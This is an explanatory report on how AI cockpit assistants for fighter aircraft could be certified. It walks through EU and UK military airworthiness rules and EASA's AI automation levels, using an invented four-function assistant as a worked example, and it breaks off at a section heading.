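# Certifying AI assistants for fighter cockpits

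## What a cockpit AI assistant is, and what certifying one means

A cockpit AI assistant is software that helps a pilot take in information, decide what to do and, in some designs, do it, and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. In a fighter, it might rank the threats around the aircraft, recommend a tactic or fly a manoeuvre. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the agreed safety requirements. Certification methods were developed for programs that engineers write line by line, and they are poorly suited to trained software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out guidance for civil uses in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from 2024. The paper classifies AI systems by how much authority they take from the human. EASA's rules do not bind military aircraft, but military authorities have begun to draw on this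 classification.

Several fighters have already flown with trained software on board. In May and June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the European defence company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E in mock combat beyond visual range against a second Gripen flown by a human. Helsing (2025) reports that Centaur flew complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Saab, which makes the Gripen, has since flown its own agents. They can support the pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. In July 2026, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), reported that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights by agents that steered a US test aircraft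 using infrared sensor data.

Dassault's work on the French Rafale comes closest to an assistant in the narrow sense. In September 2026 the company announced flight tests of two algorithms meant to support the crew, and called them mature enough for future upgrades. It did not disclose what they do, according to Satam's *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (2026). The algorithms have no contract or certification yet and are not in operational service, according to a Greek trade report, ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale* (2026).

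A test flight requires much less of the software than service does. Saab and Helsing went from concept to live flight in under six months, which is very fast, but a safety pilot over the Baltic could take control back from Centaur at any moment, so the case for letting it fly could rely on that pilot. A pilot in combat has other things to watch, so an authority approving the same software for a squadron would need reasons to trust it when nobody is supervising it, and in situations that the test team never tried.

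### Written rules and learned behaviour

Autopilots have flown aircraft for hours at a time for decades, with far more control over the aircraft than a program that merely ranks threats. What is new is where the behaviour comes from. To hold a height, an autopilot might apply a rule such as this:

pitch command = a × (height wanted − height now) − b × (rate of climb)

An engineer chose a and b, can explain why, and can work out on paper what the aircraft will do when it is 200 feet low. A real autopilot has many such rules, with logic for switching between them, but a reviewer can trace each rule to a written requirement and a test.

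A neural network is also a formula, but a very long one. It is made of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and one further number, and passes the sum through a simple curve. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Suppose a small network takes in 20 measurements about a hostile aircraft, such as its range and closing speed, has two layers of 64 units, and gives five outputs. It then has 5,829 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and training sets all of them. Anyone can read the parameters and follow the arithmetic, but no single parameter corresponds to a requirement like "a missile in flight outranks a distant fighter". If the network follows that rule at all, the rule is spread across the parameters.

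*Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a Munich master's thesis on military aviation, traces the trouble with conventional certification to this data-driven behaviour. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, the regulator EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may not be able to describe such behaviour fully by passing requirements down from system to component, as they would in conventional development. A learned system can also be sensitive to changes in its surroundings or in the quality of its data, and people may trust its output too much or too little.

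Developers have two main ways of finding the parameters for an assistant. In supervised learning, they start from examples labeled with the right answer. For threat ranking, these could be many thousands of moments from exercises and simulations, each with the order in which experienced pilots would deal with the threats. The training program runs an example through the network, uses a "cost function" to measure how far the output is from the pilots' answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. Developers hold back a separate test set, because a network can do well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. But if the pilots who supplied the answers all underrated a certain radar, the network will underrate it too, and a test set from the same pilots will not expose the error.

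Reinforcement learning needs no such answers. The program, called an agent, practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results of its actions. Training adjusts its parameters to favour actions that earn more reward. Centaur learned this way through self-play, practising against versions of itself. Helsing says this can provide decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours, and Saab's agents have accumulated millions of simulated flight hours. An agent may find tactics that no pilot would have thought to write down, but it also learns to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated missile turns a little too slowly, the agent will learn to out-turn it, a tactic that could fail against the real missile. EASA's 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning for later, and a third issue that covers it did not go out for comment until June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

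In what EASA terms offline learning, developers freeze the model at the end of development, and every aircraft carries the same parameters until somebody loads a new version. In online learning, the parameters keep changing in service as the aircraft meets new data. An authority that has examined a frozen model knows what will fly, but an online learner could drift from the examined version after a single sortie, and two aircraft in the same squadron might soon behave differently. A frozen model's disadvantage in a fighter is that it does not adapt when the enemy changes tactics. Even a frozen model differs between laboratory and cockpit, because engineers have to convert it into an "inference model" that fits the aircraft's computer, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and the evidence has to hold for that converted version.

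### What an authority approves

An authority approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers the type, but each aircraft built also needs confirmation that it matches the design and is fit to fly. The authority would normally treat an AI assistant as a change to a fighter it has already approved. It would assess the assistant together with the sensors that supply its data, the displays that show its advice and the flight controls it can move.

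The approval rests on a safety assessment. Engineers list the system's functions and work out what happens if each one stops, goes wrong, or goes wrong without anyone noticing. Any outcome that affects the aircraft or the people in it is a failure condition, rated from minor to catastrophic, and the more severe it is, the rarer it has to be. The engineers then trace each condition down through the design to show that no fault, and no likely combination of faults, causes it too often. A threat display that goes blank is usually a milder failure than one that omits a missile without warning, because the pilot notices the blank display at once and falls back on other instruments.

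This way of counting suits parts that wear out or break. A software mistake is there from the first flight and causes harm whenever circumstances trigger it, and engineers have no accepted way to estimate the rate in advance. Aviation authorities therefore require rigorous development instead. A function's development assurance level (DAL) sets how much rigour is needed, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers have to run more checks, and people who did not write the software have to do more of them. A DAL tells an authority how hard people looked for mistakes, and is not a measured failure rate. With hand-written code, they look by tracing each requirement to the lines that implement it and to the tests that exercise those lines. Requirements can't be traced to the individual weights of a neural network in this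 way, so EASA proposes an extension, learning assurance, that moves much of the scrutiny to the data and the training.

Qualification is the military customer's finding that a system performs its mission as specified, and it is separate from certification, which concerns safety. (Civil regulators use the word differently, for the approval of software tools that developers rely on.) An assistant that only ever advised a gentle left turn might pass a peacetime safety assessment, but no air force would want it. An assistant that evaded every missile in the simulator by pulling harder than the airframe can stand should fail certification, however well it fights. The two findings overlap in combat, because bad advice about a missile can kill the crew just as a jammed control surface can, and somebody has to decide whether certification or qualification covers such a death.

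### The example assistant

This report uses an invented assistant as an example to make the later steps easier to follow. The assistant is installed in a single-seat fighter and cannot release weapons, and its makers froze all its models before delivery. Centaur already performs much of the assistant's second and third functions in flight tests.

| Function | What it does | How its makers built it | The pilot's part |
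|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Ranks threats | Neural network, supervised learning on pilots' rankings | Reads the ranking and may ignore it |
| F2 | Recommends a defensive manoeuvre | Neural network, reinforcement learning in a simulator | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| F3 | Flies that manoeuvre | Neural network, reinforcement learning; sends commands to the ordinary flight controls | Starts it with a switch, stops it by moving the stick |
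| F4 | Reassigns tasks between the assistant and the pilot during flight | Neural network that estimates the pilot's workload, with written rules on which tasks may move | Sees each change on the display and can take any task back |

In a hypothetical engagement, the fighter is at 30,000 feet with two hostile aircraft 40 miles ahead. The pilot is steering the radar by hand to track both. The warning receiver detects a missile battery on the ground to the right, and a few seconds later the battery fires. F1 moves the missile to the top of the list, above the two aircraft. F2 recommends a hard descending turn that will put the missile off the wingtip, where its guidance has more trouble following the fighter. The pilot presses the switch, and F3 rolls the aircraft and pulls. The pilot can barely reach the radar controls under the load of the turn, so F4 takes over the radar and notes this on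 the display. The missile passes behind. F3 levels the wings and F4 hands back the radar, but the screen now shows only one hostile aircraft because F4 followed the nearer one and lost the other.

The assistant did well by most standards, since the fighter is still flying, but a certifier would still have questions. The pilot had perhaps three seconds to judge F2's advice, which is enough time to press a switch but hardly enough to decide that the advice is wrong. F3 began its descent with plenty of height, but the same manoeuvre at 2,000 feet might fly the aircraft into a hillside unless something outside the network prevents it. It is also unclear whether the pilot, straining against the turn, read the line about the radar.

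A project to certify this assistant would begin with the applicant, usually the fighter's manufacturer, and the authority agreeing on which rules apply. EASA advises civil authorities to ask first for the intended function, the operating limits, the human's role, the sources of data, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring in service, and to settle detailed approval routes later. A military authority could reasonably use the same list. The parties then classify each function by how much authority it takes from the pilot and rate the consequences of its failure, which largely determines how much evidence the authority will want. Next the developers specify the conditions in which the assistant has to work, train and check the models against them, and collect results from simulation and flight. They set limits on what the assistant may do by itself and define how the pilot overrules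 it, while the customer tests whether the tactical advice is worth having. After approval, each retrained model needs a new decision, and every other nation that flies the type has to decide whether to accept the first nation's finding. Real projects also return to earlier steps. For example, a catastrophic rating for F3 may persuade the designers to give it less authority, and they then have to repeat the classification.

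## Which authority certifies a combat assistant, and under which rules

The applicant first establishes which state is responsible for the aircraft, because a fighter comes under the military airworthiness authority of the state that operates it, whereas EASA certifies an airliner's design for the whole EU. The applicant then searches the fighter's certification basis, the agreed list of requirements that its design has to meet, for requirements that fit the new equipment. Where none fit, the applicant and the authority have to write new ones. Writing requirements is most of the work for a learned assistant, because no Western military authority appears to have issued a complete set for trained software.

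### Why EU law leaves fighters out

EASA gets its powers from Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the Basic Regulation. Under Article 2(3)(a), the regulation does not apply to aircraft while they carry out military, police, customs or similar work under a member state's control. Article 2(6) lets a member state apply some of the civil rules to such aircraft if it thinks those rules would work. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) describes military aviation as the member states' prerogative and responsibility.

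Manufacturers sometimes choose to bring a military aircraft to EASA, with member states' support. EASA calls this approach "as civil as possible, as military as needed", and it is meant for dual-use aircraft and military versions of civil designs. For a tanker based on an airliner, for instance, EASA could certify most of the aircraft and leave the refuelling equipment to the military. A fighter has no civil version, so this route is of little use for certifying its assistant.

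Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the company behind F4's workload estimator also sold it for airliners, only the airliner version would come under civil rules.

Even in civil aviation, the EU AI Act applies mostly indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that new aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The UK has left the EU, so neither regulation would govern a British fighter in any case.

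### The standing of EASA's texts

EASA has published four main texts on AI since 2023, but none of them is binding, even on civil applicants.

| Text | Date | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | EASA's aims and plan of work | A plan |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists or works with a human | Guidance, which EASA applies project by project |
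| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Draft specifications on trustworthy AI | A proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Wider draft guidance | A draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but EASA can make their guidance compulsory for a particular applicant through a special condition. This is a requirement that EASA writes for one product when it has a feature that the existing specifications do not cover. EASA is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

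EASA began formal rulemaking with the NPA, in which it proposes "detailed specifications" that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. These would be soft law, meaning standards that EASA recognises as a way to satisfy a binding rule. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations that the agency intends to amend, which range from initial airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers and are all civil. EASA also based the work on Issue 2, which does not cover reinforcement learning, so the first proposal is a poor fit for F2 and F3.

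*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) for 2026, to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the second NPA as still to come on 10 September 2026. EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first NPA either.

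Proposed Issue 3 matters more to the example assistant because it covers reinforcement learning. EASA also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge, and Level 3, for operations in which the human may be remote or absent. A blog post by mefby on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes another addition, called "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

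It would be hard to give a missile-evading assistant that credit, because its benefit is survival under fire and civil safety assessments do not count enemy missiles among the hazards. A military authority that borrowed the idea would have to decide whether lives saved in combat can justify less rigour in development. EASA's consultation page still lists the draft as "Proposed Issue 3", so any project relying on it now risks a change in the wording.

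### The UK notice, step by step

The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has published five pages of advice specifically on learned software in military aircraft, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (RN/2025/04). It covers safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The MAA intended it for decision-support tools as well as control systems, so F1 and F2 are not exempt just because they only advise.

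The notice is guidance too. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) states in its index of such notices, *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), that they "do not constitute Regulatory requirements". The MAA's ordinary certification process is binding, and the notice explains how to take learned software through it.

For a certified aircraft such as a fighter, the applicant should begin by raising a Military Certification Review Item (MCRI), the document in which the applicant and the MAA agree how to certify an unusual feature. Typically the applicant explains why the existing requirements do not fit and proposes a substitute, the MAA replies, and the exchange continues until they agree.

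An MCRI for F3 might first note that the fighter's existing requirements assume engineers can trace each flight-control command to a written rule. F3's commands come from a trained network, so the applicant would propose evidence about the training, plus a conventional monitor that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. The MAA might reply that the monitor must also work when the height sensor has failed, and the applicant would revise the proposal.

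The MAA suggests several sources for the content, including EASA's roadmap and Issue 2, the University of York's AMLAS method for building a safety case around machine learning, and ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard in preparation. Letting applicants choose among them is sensible while the field is changing, but two applicants with similar software could end up with rather different obligations.

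#### At least as good as what it replaces

The applicant has to set clear performance targets for the learned component in its operating context. The evidence that it meets them has to give confidence in proportion to the risk if it fails. If the component replaces or supports existing software, a human decision or both, the applicant also has to consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the new arrangement is "globally at least equivalent" may be enough.

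The comparison is fairly easy for F1. If the fighter's warning receiver already ranks threats from a fixed table, the applicant can run F1 and the receiver on the same recorded engagements and count the mistakes each makes. F2 takes over part of a judgement that pilots make themselves. An air force may have no written target for how often a pilot should choose the right turn, so somebody would first have to measure how often pilots do.

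The notice also does not define "globally". Suppose that pilots flying 1,000 simulated missile attacks without F2 lose the aircraft 300 times, always to the missile. With F2 they lose it 200 times, but 20 of those losses happen because they follow its advice and fly into the ground. F2 is better if only the total number of losses counts. But if flying into the ground has its own target, F2 fails, because it has introduced a kind of accident that did not happen before. The second reading seems safer for an airworthiness authority, which judges whether the aircraft is fit to fly, but the applicant should get the definition into the MCRI before anyone runs the simulations.

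#### Fixed models, ordinary monitors and a warning

For early applications, the MAA recommends training methods suited to the task, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets. After training, the models should stay fixed and operate only within a defined range of conditions. F1 matches this description. F2 and F3 are fixed but were trained with reinforcement learning. The notice does not rule that out, though the applicant would have to argue that the method is appropriate.

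The MAA also wants designers to make the learned part less critical, for example by surrounding it with traditionally developed safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. This is nearly a requirement, because the MAA concedes that it cannot yet prescribe a way to assure learned software without help from the system's architecture. With a monitor in place, the applicant has to show that the monitor would stop F3 in time to avoid a hillside, rather than that F3 would never fly into one. Engineers can show this largely with familiar methods.

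The MAA expects "significant certification challenges" for adaptive systems, in which a safety-related function can adjust its behaviour using real-time feedback. This clearly covers online learning, which the example assistant does not use. F4 is a less clear case. Its parameters are frozen, but it moves tasks back and forth according to live estimates of the pilot's workload, which fits the MAA's description if read literally. An ordinary autopilot would fit it too, so the MAA probably means something narrower. The applicant should still settle the question at the start, because the answer could decide whether F4 is worth submitting.

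The applicant will be unable to show that it has met some requirements, either because no suitable standard exists or because the AI is too unpredictable. For these, it bases its safety case on the MAA's general safety principles, supports it with evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and monitors the system in service for signs that the safety argument is wrong. Testing cannot cover every foreseeable condition, and the MAA does not accept it as a substitute for disciplined development. The MAA expects the applicant to assume that the software may sometimes behave abnormally and to design for that.

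#### What changed from the 2024 notice

The notice replaced the Military Aviation Authority (MAA)'s two-page *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*, from February 2024. The older text covered only safety-critical systems that directly influenced the aircraft, and described AI as inherently non-deterministic. It required fail-safe modes and told applicants to use the existing principles until the MAA issued standards for AI. It had no MCRI step, no test of equivalence and no advice on fixed models or monitors.

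In 2025 the MAA widened the scope to safety-related systems, dropped the description of AI as non-deterministic, and acknowledged that AI may improve air safety. It also dropped the promise of a "comprehensive suite of standards" and referred applicants to other bodies' guidance. The new text is probably more useful, because an applicant can begin work with it. As of 25 August 2026, when the MAA last updated its index, it had not revised the text, and its four notices that year covered other matters.

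### Germany, France, Italy and the European Defence Agency

Germany's military airworthiness authority is the Luftfahrtamt, the Bundeswehr's aviation office. In France, the procurement agency DGA certifies the design, while a separate directorate, the DSAÉ, oversees the airworthiness of the fleet. Italy gives the task to its directorate for air armaments and airworthiness. None of the three countries appears to have published a counterpart to the UK notice. If the two algorithms that Dassault has flown on the Rafale go into service, the DGA will probably have to agree requirements for them case by case.

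*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a 2025 paper by Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, also concludes that current regulations and standards do not cover the shift from written rules to behaviour learned from data. In 2023, Capdevila Llompart had found that military efforts lagged behind civil ones and proposed a NATO standardisation agreement to close the gap.

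The requirements and criteria these countries share come from the MAWA Forum, a group of military airworthiness authorities set up by the European Defence Agency (EDA). The forum wrote common procedural requirements, the EMARs, which take effect when a state puts them into its own rules. It also wrote the *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC)* (2018), a 675-page handbook of technical criteria. An authority "tailors" the handbook by marking each criterion as applicable or not, with reasons, and adding measurable values where they help. It may not delete an applicable criterion, and tailoring is not supposed to make the criteria easier to meet.

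The handbook has sections on software safety and on computer systems and software, but none on trained models. It allows an authority to add criteria where an unusual design needs them. A German or Italian authority could therefore write a criterion for F3, for instance that no output of the network may take the aircraft below a set height. The handbook gives no guidance on what such a criterion should contain.

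De Cacqueray and colleagues think that authorities using EMACC may need to supplement EASA's specifications with further military standards, which emphasise mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics. In one of their two invented cases, a network on a drone finds military targets in infrared images and passes them to a human operator. A safety assessment gives the network level E, the lowest, because a wrong answer does not endanger the drone. A purely safety-based scheme would therefore impose almost no requirements on the network, even though the mission depends on it. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommend full learning assurance as good practice.

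The EDA published a white paper on AI, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in 2025. Experts from industry, universities and defence ministries wrote it to identify the relevant regulations and standards, set out the main requirements for trusted AI, and recommend research. They intended it as a foundation for future standards. An applicant could cite it to an authority but could not use it as a certification standard.

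### The United States

The American counterpart to EMACC is the Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, from 2014. The MAWA Forum revised all the EMACC criteria in 2018 to align with the American text. A US programme likewise tailors the handbook into a certification basis for one aircraft. The handbook has criteria for software and its development but, like EMACC, no separate set for models that learn from data.

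The Air Force supplements the handbook with airworthiness bulletins, which explain how to apply its process. A bulletin is quicker to issue than a new edition of the handbook, so an applicant would look in the bulletins for an Air Force position on neural networks. If no bulletin states one, the position would be in the certification basis agreed for a particular aircraft. The AI-flown F-16 and the X-62 both flew as test aircraft under human supervision, so they do not provide a model for service approval.

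### A UK certification basis for the example assistant

For a British fighter, the project would keep the existing certification basis for everything the assistant does not affect. For a modern type, that basis would draw on Defence Standard 00-970, the Ministry of Defence's design and airworthiness requirements. The assistant's conventional software, such as the display, the monitor around F3, and F4's written rules, can follow DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software. Defence Standard 00-055 covers the safety of programmable equipment, and 00-056 covers safety management. The ministry's AI policy, JSP 936, also applies.

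That leaves the four networks, for which the applicant would raise one or more MCRIs. The likely points of negotiation differ by function.

| Function | Most useful source | What the MCRI has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| F1, ranks threats | EASA Issue 2 | Accuracy targets, and the existing ranking to compare it with |
| F2, recommends a manoeuvre | EASA Proposed Issue 3, as a draft | Whether reinforcement learning is acceptable, and what counts as equivalent to a pilot's own choice |
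| F3, flies the manoeuvre | EASA Proposed Issue 3, plus ordinary standards for the monitor | Which limits the monitor enforces, and how much of the safety case it carries |
| F4, reassigns tasks | EASA Issue 2 | Whether the MAA regards it as adaptive |

The MCRI should name the exact version of each source, so that if EASA changes its objectives for reinforcement learning before it finalises Issue 3, the applicant and the MAA will know which wording they agreed to and can decide whether to adopt the new one.

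The applicant does not have to submit all four functions together. F1 is very close to the early application the MAA describes, and the applicant can compare it against something measurable. A cautious applicant might submit F1 first and F3 later, once the MAA has some experience of learned software and the monitor has flown.

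## Assigning an EASA level to a tactical assistant

Once the applicant and the authority have agreed which documents to use, the applicant assigns the assistant one of EASA's AI levels, according to how much authority it takes from the pilot. Under objective CL-01 of EASA's Issue 2, the applicant classifies the system and justifies the result. The example assistant is Level 2B, the highest level that Issue 2 covers, because F4 moves tasks between the assistant and the pilot in real time. Without F4, it would be Level 2A.

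Issue 2 does not cover training by reinforcement learning, but EASA applies the classification chapter to every kind of learning, so the applicant can use it to classify F2 and F3. There is also a precedent in Capdevila Llompart's 2023 thesis, where she classified military airborne systems and examined one in detail, a vision system for guiding a tanker's refuelling boom.

### Six levels and four kinds of oversight

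EASA started from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, who divided the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In a missile attack, the stages might be detecting the missile's radar, working out when the missile will arrive, choosing a turn and moving the controls. EASA asks whether the system supports the human at each stage or does the work automatically, and how much authority the human keeps.

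| Level | EASA's name in Issue 2 | What the system does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the human in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports the human in deciding | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically on directed decisions | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, supervised | Partial |
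| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, non-supervised | Not applicable |

EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. If the system always needs the pilot's approval, the pilot has full authority, even when the system does all the flying.

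The words "directed", "supervised", "safeguarded" and "non-supervised" describe the human's oversight. Under directed oversight (2A), the pilot monitors the system's tasks and can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under supervised oversight (2B), the pilot and the system work from a shared picture of the situation. The pilot can still intervene in every action but cannot check every decision, because the system takes some of them fairly independently. Under safeguarded oversight, the human watches the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. In a non-supervised operation, no human can override the system.

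### The rules for choosing a level

The applicant begins by listing the people who will use the system, their goals and the high-level tasks they will perform with it. EASA defines a high-level task as a cluster of tasks at the highest level at which the human and the system interact. One of EASA's examples is descending the aircraft, which includes smaller tasks such as setting the throttle and airbrakes. For F3, the high-level task would be flying the evasive manoeuvre, and holding a particular bank angle would be a smaller task within it.

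The applicant classifies by high-level task. F3's network might adjust the controls dozens of times a second, and the pilot doesn't approve each adjustment. Classified alone, that inner loop would look like Level 3B, which doesn't fit a function that the pilot starts with a switch and stops by moving the stick. EASA warns that dividing a system this finely can result in too high a level. The applicant also leaves out tasks that only the human performs and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning.

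If parts of the system reach different levels, the highest one applies to the whole system. The level is based on full capability, so F3 counts even if pilots use it on only one sortie in fifty. The level is also static, so it does not drop when the pilot switches F4 off. By contrast, Sheridan's scales of automation and PACT, a scheme for combat aircraft, can describe who has a task at a given moment. An applicant in doubt between two levels should assume the higher one.

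### Where one level ends and the next begins

Level 1A covers any use of machine learning to improve the information a human is given, including sorting it, combining it and predicting from it. EASA's worked example is a landing aid by the Swiss company Daedalean, which finds the runway in a camera image and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. EASA classifies the aid as 1A because it doesn't suggest any action.

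A system reaches 1B when it helps the human choose between courses of action, even if it shows only two of those available. In another of EASA's examples, software listens to air traffic control, picks out a radio frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who accepts or amends it.

The boundary between 1B and 2A depends on who carries out the decision, but EASA describes it somewhat inconsistently. In the introduction to Issue 2, EASA assigns all Level 1 actions to the human. In the detailed guidance, it accepts that a Level 1 system may act automatically in some operations and says this does not affect the level. The radio example stays at 1B even if the avionics tune the radio automatically once the pilot accepts. Yet 2A includes systems that automatically carry out what the pilot has decided, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach. It also includes automatic decisions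 that the pilot can monitor and reverse, such as an automatic landing system's decision to continue to the runway, which the pilot could reverse by climbing away.

#### Cooperation and collaboration

The boundary between 2A and 2B matters most for the example assistant. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the human reach the human's own goal, follows a predefined division of tasks, and gives feedback on its decisions and actions. In collaboration (2B), the human and the system pursue a shared goal and solve the problem jointly. EASA expects them to share situation awareness (a common understanding of what is going on) and to change their strategy and division of tasks in real time. Communication is therefore essential at 2B but less important at 2A. EASA notes that software has a "situation representation" and that it uses "awareness" for software only for ease of reading.

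EASA separates the allocation scheme, which is every task the system may ever hold, from the allocation pattern, which is the set it holds at a particular time. The scheme is fixed at both levels 2A and 2B, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. For example, an assistant's scheme might let it operate the radar and the countermeasures but never the weapons. If it always operates the radar while F3 is flying and never otherwise, the pattern is predefined, although it changes during the sortie. If it takes the radar whenever it estimates that the pilot is overloaded, the pattern is dynamic. A useful test for a predefined pattern is whether a pilot who knows the flight plan and the switch positions could say who has the radar without looking.

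#### Level 3

At Level 2, the human must be able to intervene in every decision or action. At Level 3A, EASA requires this ability only for cases where safety requires intervention. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. Levels 3A and 3B differ in whether a human takes any part in the operation, and in Issue 2 EASA left refining this boundary for later.

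### What Proposed Issue 3 changes

In Issue 2, EASA calls the whole of Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The name was still in use in November 2025, when Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported the first rulemaking proposal. By June 2026, EASA was calling Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". In the draft of Issue 3, according to mefby, EASA uses "teaming" only for Level 2B. F3 therefore counts as teaming under Issue 2 but not under the draft, and a contract that uses the word should specify which issue it follows.

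EASA has also added a Level 0, which it describes in its September 2026 conference paper as automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decision-making. A network that only sorted flight recordings for maintenance staff might qualify if nobody interacted with it directly. F4's workload estimator doesn't interact directly with the pilot either, but its output determines who operates the radar, so it should not count as Level 0.

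For Level 3, mefby describes two new forms of oversight. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. EASA intends both to satisfy the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A military authority might want to use delegated oversight for actions that are too fast for any pilot to follow.

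### Classifying the example assistant

F1 is level 1A, because EASA expressly includes organising information by some criterion at that level, and F1 ranks threats. The classification is open to some doubt because the pilots who labelled the training data ranked threats in the order they would deal with them, so the list contains some advice about what to do first. But it gives no advice on whether to turn, climb or jam the missile's radar, so 1A seems defensible. If the display added "evade this one now", F1 would be supporting a decision and would move to 1B.

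F2 is Level 1B because it suggests one manoeuvre but does not start it. The pilot accepts the suggestion or does something else, much as with the radio frequency.

F3 is Level 2A. The pilot makes the decision by pressing the switch, and the network carries it out. The division of tasks is predefined because F3 flies from the moment the pilot presses the switch until the manoeuvre ends or the pilot moves the stick. F3 does not need the pilot's view of the battle to do this.

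F4 is 2B, although an applicant could make two arguments for a lower level. The first is that F4's network only estimates workload, which is analysis of information and hence 1A, while ordinary written rules reassign the tasks. But EASA counts the conventional software that processes a learned component's output as part of that component. Separating the estimate from its only use would also be the kind of splitting that EASA warns against. The high-level task is sharing the work between pilot and assistant, and the network's estimate determines how F4 shares it.

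The other argument, that written rules make the pattern predefined, would mean that no frozen system could ever be 2B, because the makers fix all of a frozen model's responses in advance. If the rule is that the radar moves when estimated workload passes 80%, the makers have fixed the threshold, but the pilot cannot know before the engagement when the estimate will pass it. F4 also takes the radar without asking, which gives it some authority in EASA's sense.

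F4 closely resembles part of Proxima, a virtual co-pilot meant to support a single pilot in a large transport aircraft. EASA invented Proxima for Issue 2 because it knew of no compelling real example at Level 2. Proxima estimates the pilot's workload, detects incapacitation and adapts its support accordingly. EASA classifies its automatic configuration of the aircraft as 2A and its handling of communications and failures as 2B, so Proxima as a whole is 2B.

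| Function | High-level task | Level | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Assess the threats | 1A | 1B if the display tells the pilot what to do about them |
| F2 | Choose a defensive manoeuvre | 1B | 2A or higher if F2 can start the manoeuvre |
| F3 | Fly the manoeuvre | 2A | 2B or higher if F3 decides when to begin |
| F4 | Share the work | 2B | 2A if the division of tasks follows a fixed plan |
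| Whole assistant | Survive the engagement | 2B | 2A if the makers remove F4 or give it a fixed plan |

#### The highest level or the closest one?

The assistant as a whole is 2B under the highest-level rule, but one case study in Issue 2 uses a different approach. It classifies an experimental Boeing system that taxis an airliner around an airport while the crew watches. The system also reads clearances back to ground control without asking the crew, which gives it some authority and would make it 2B. The case study nevertheless classifies it as 2A, on the grounds that a system should take the level it "most closely aligns with". On that approach, the example assistant might also be 2A, since only one of its four functions reaches 2B.

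The highest-level rule should probably prevail, because EASA gives it as the expected way to meet CL-01, whereas the case studies are only meant to try out the guidance. One can also accept Boeing's result without accepting the reasoning, by treating the readback as a small step within the high-level task of taxiing. This argument does not work for F4, because sharing the work is itself a high-level task.

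The applicant has more freedom in deciding what counts as one system. A cautious applicant might submit F1 alone, and F1 would then be a 1A system. An applicant that installs all four functions has a much weaker case for calling them four systems, because F2 recommends the manoeuvre that F3 flies, and F4 acts on the workload that the manoeuvre creates. EASA cites the usual aviation definition of a system as a combination of related items arranged to perform a specific function, and the four functions together fit it well.

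### Three hard cases

#### One option and three seconds to choose

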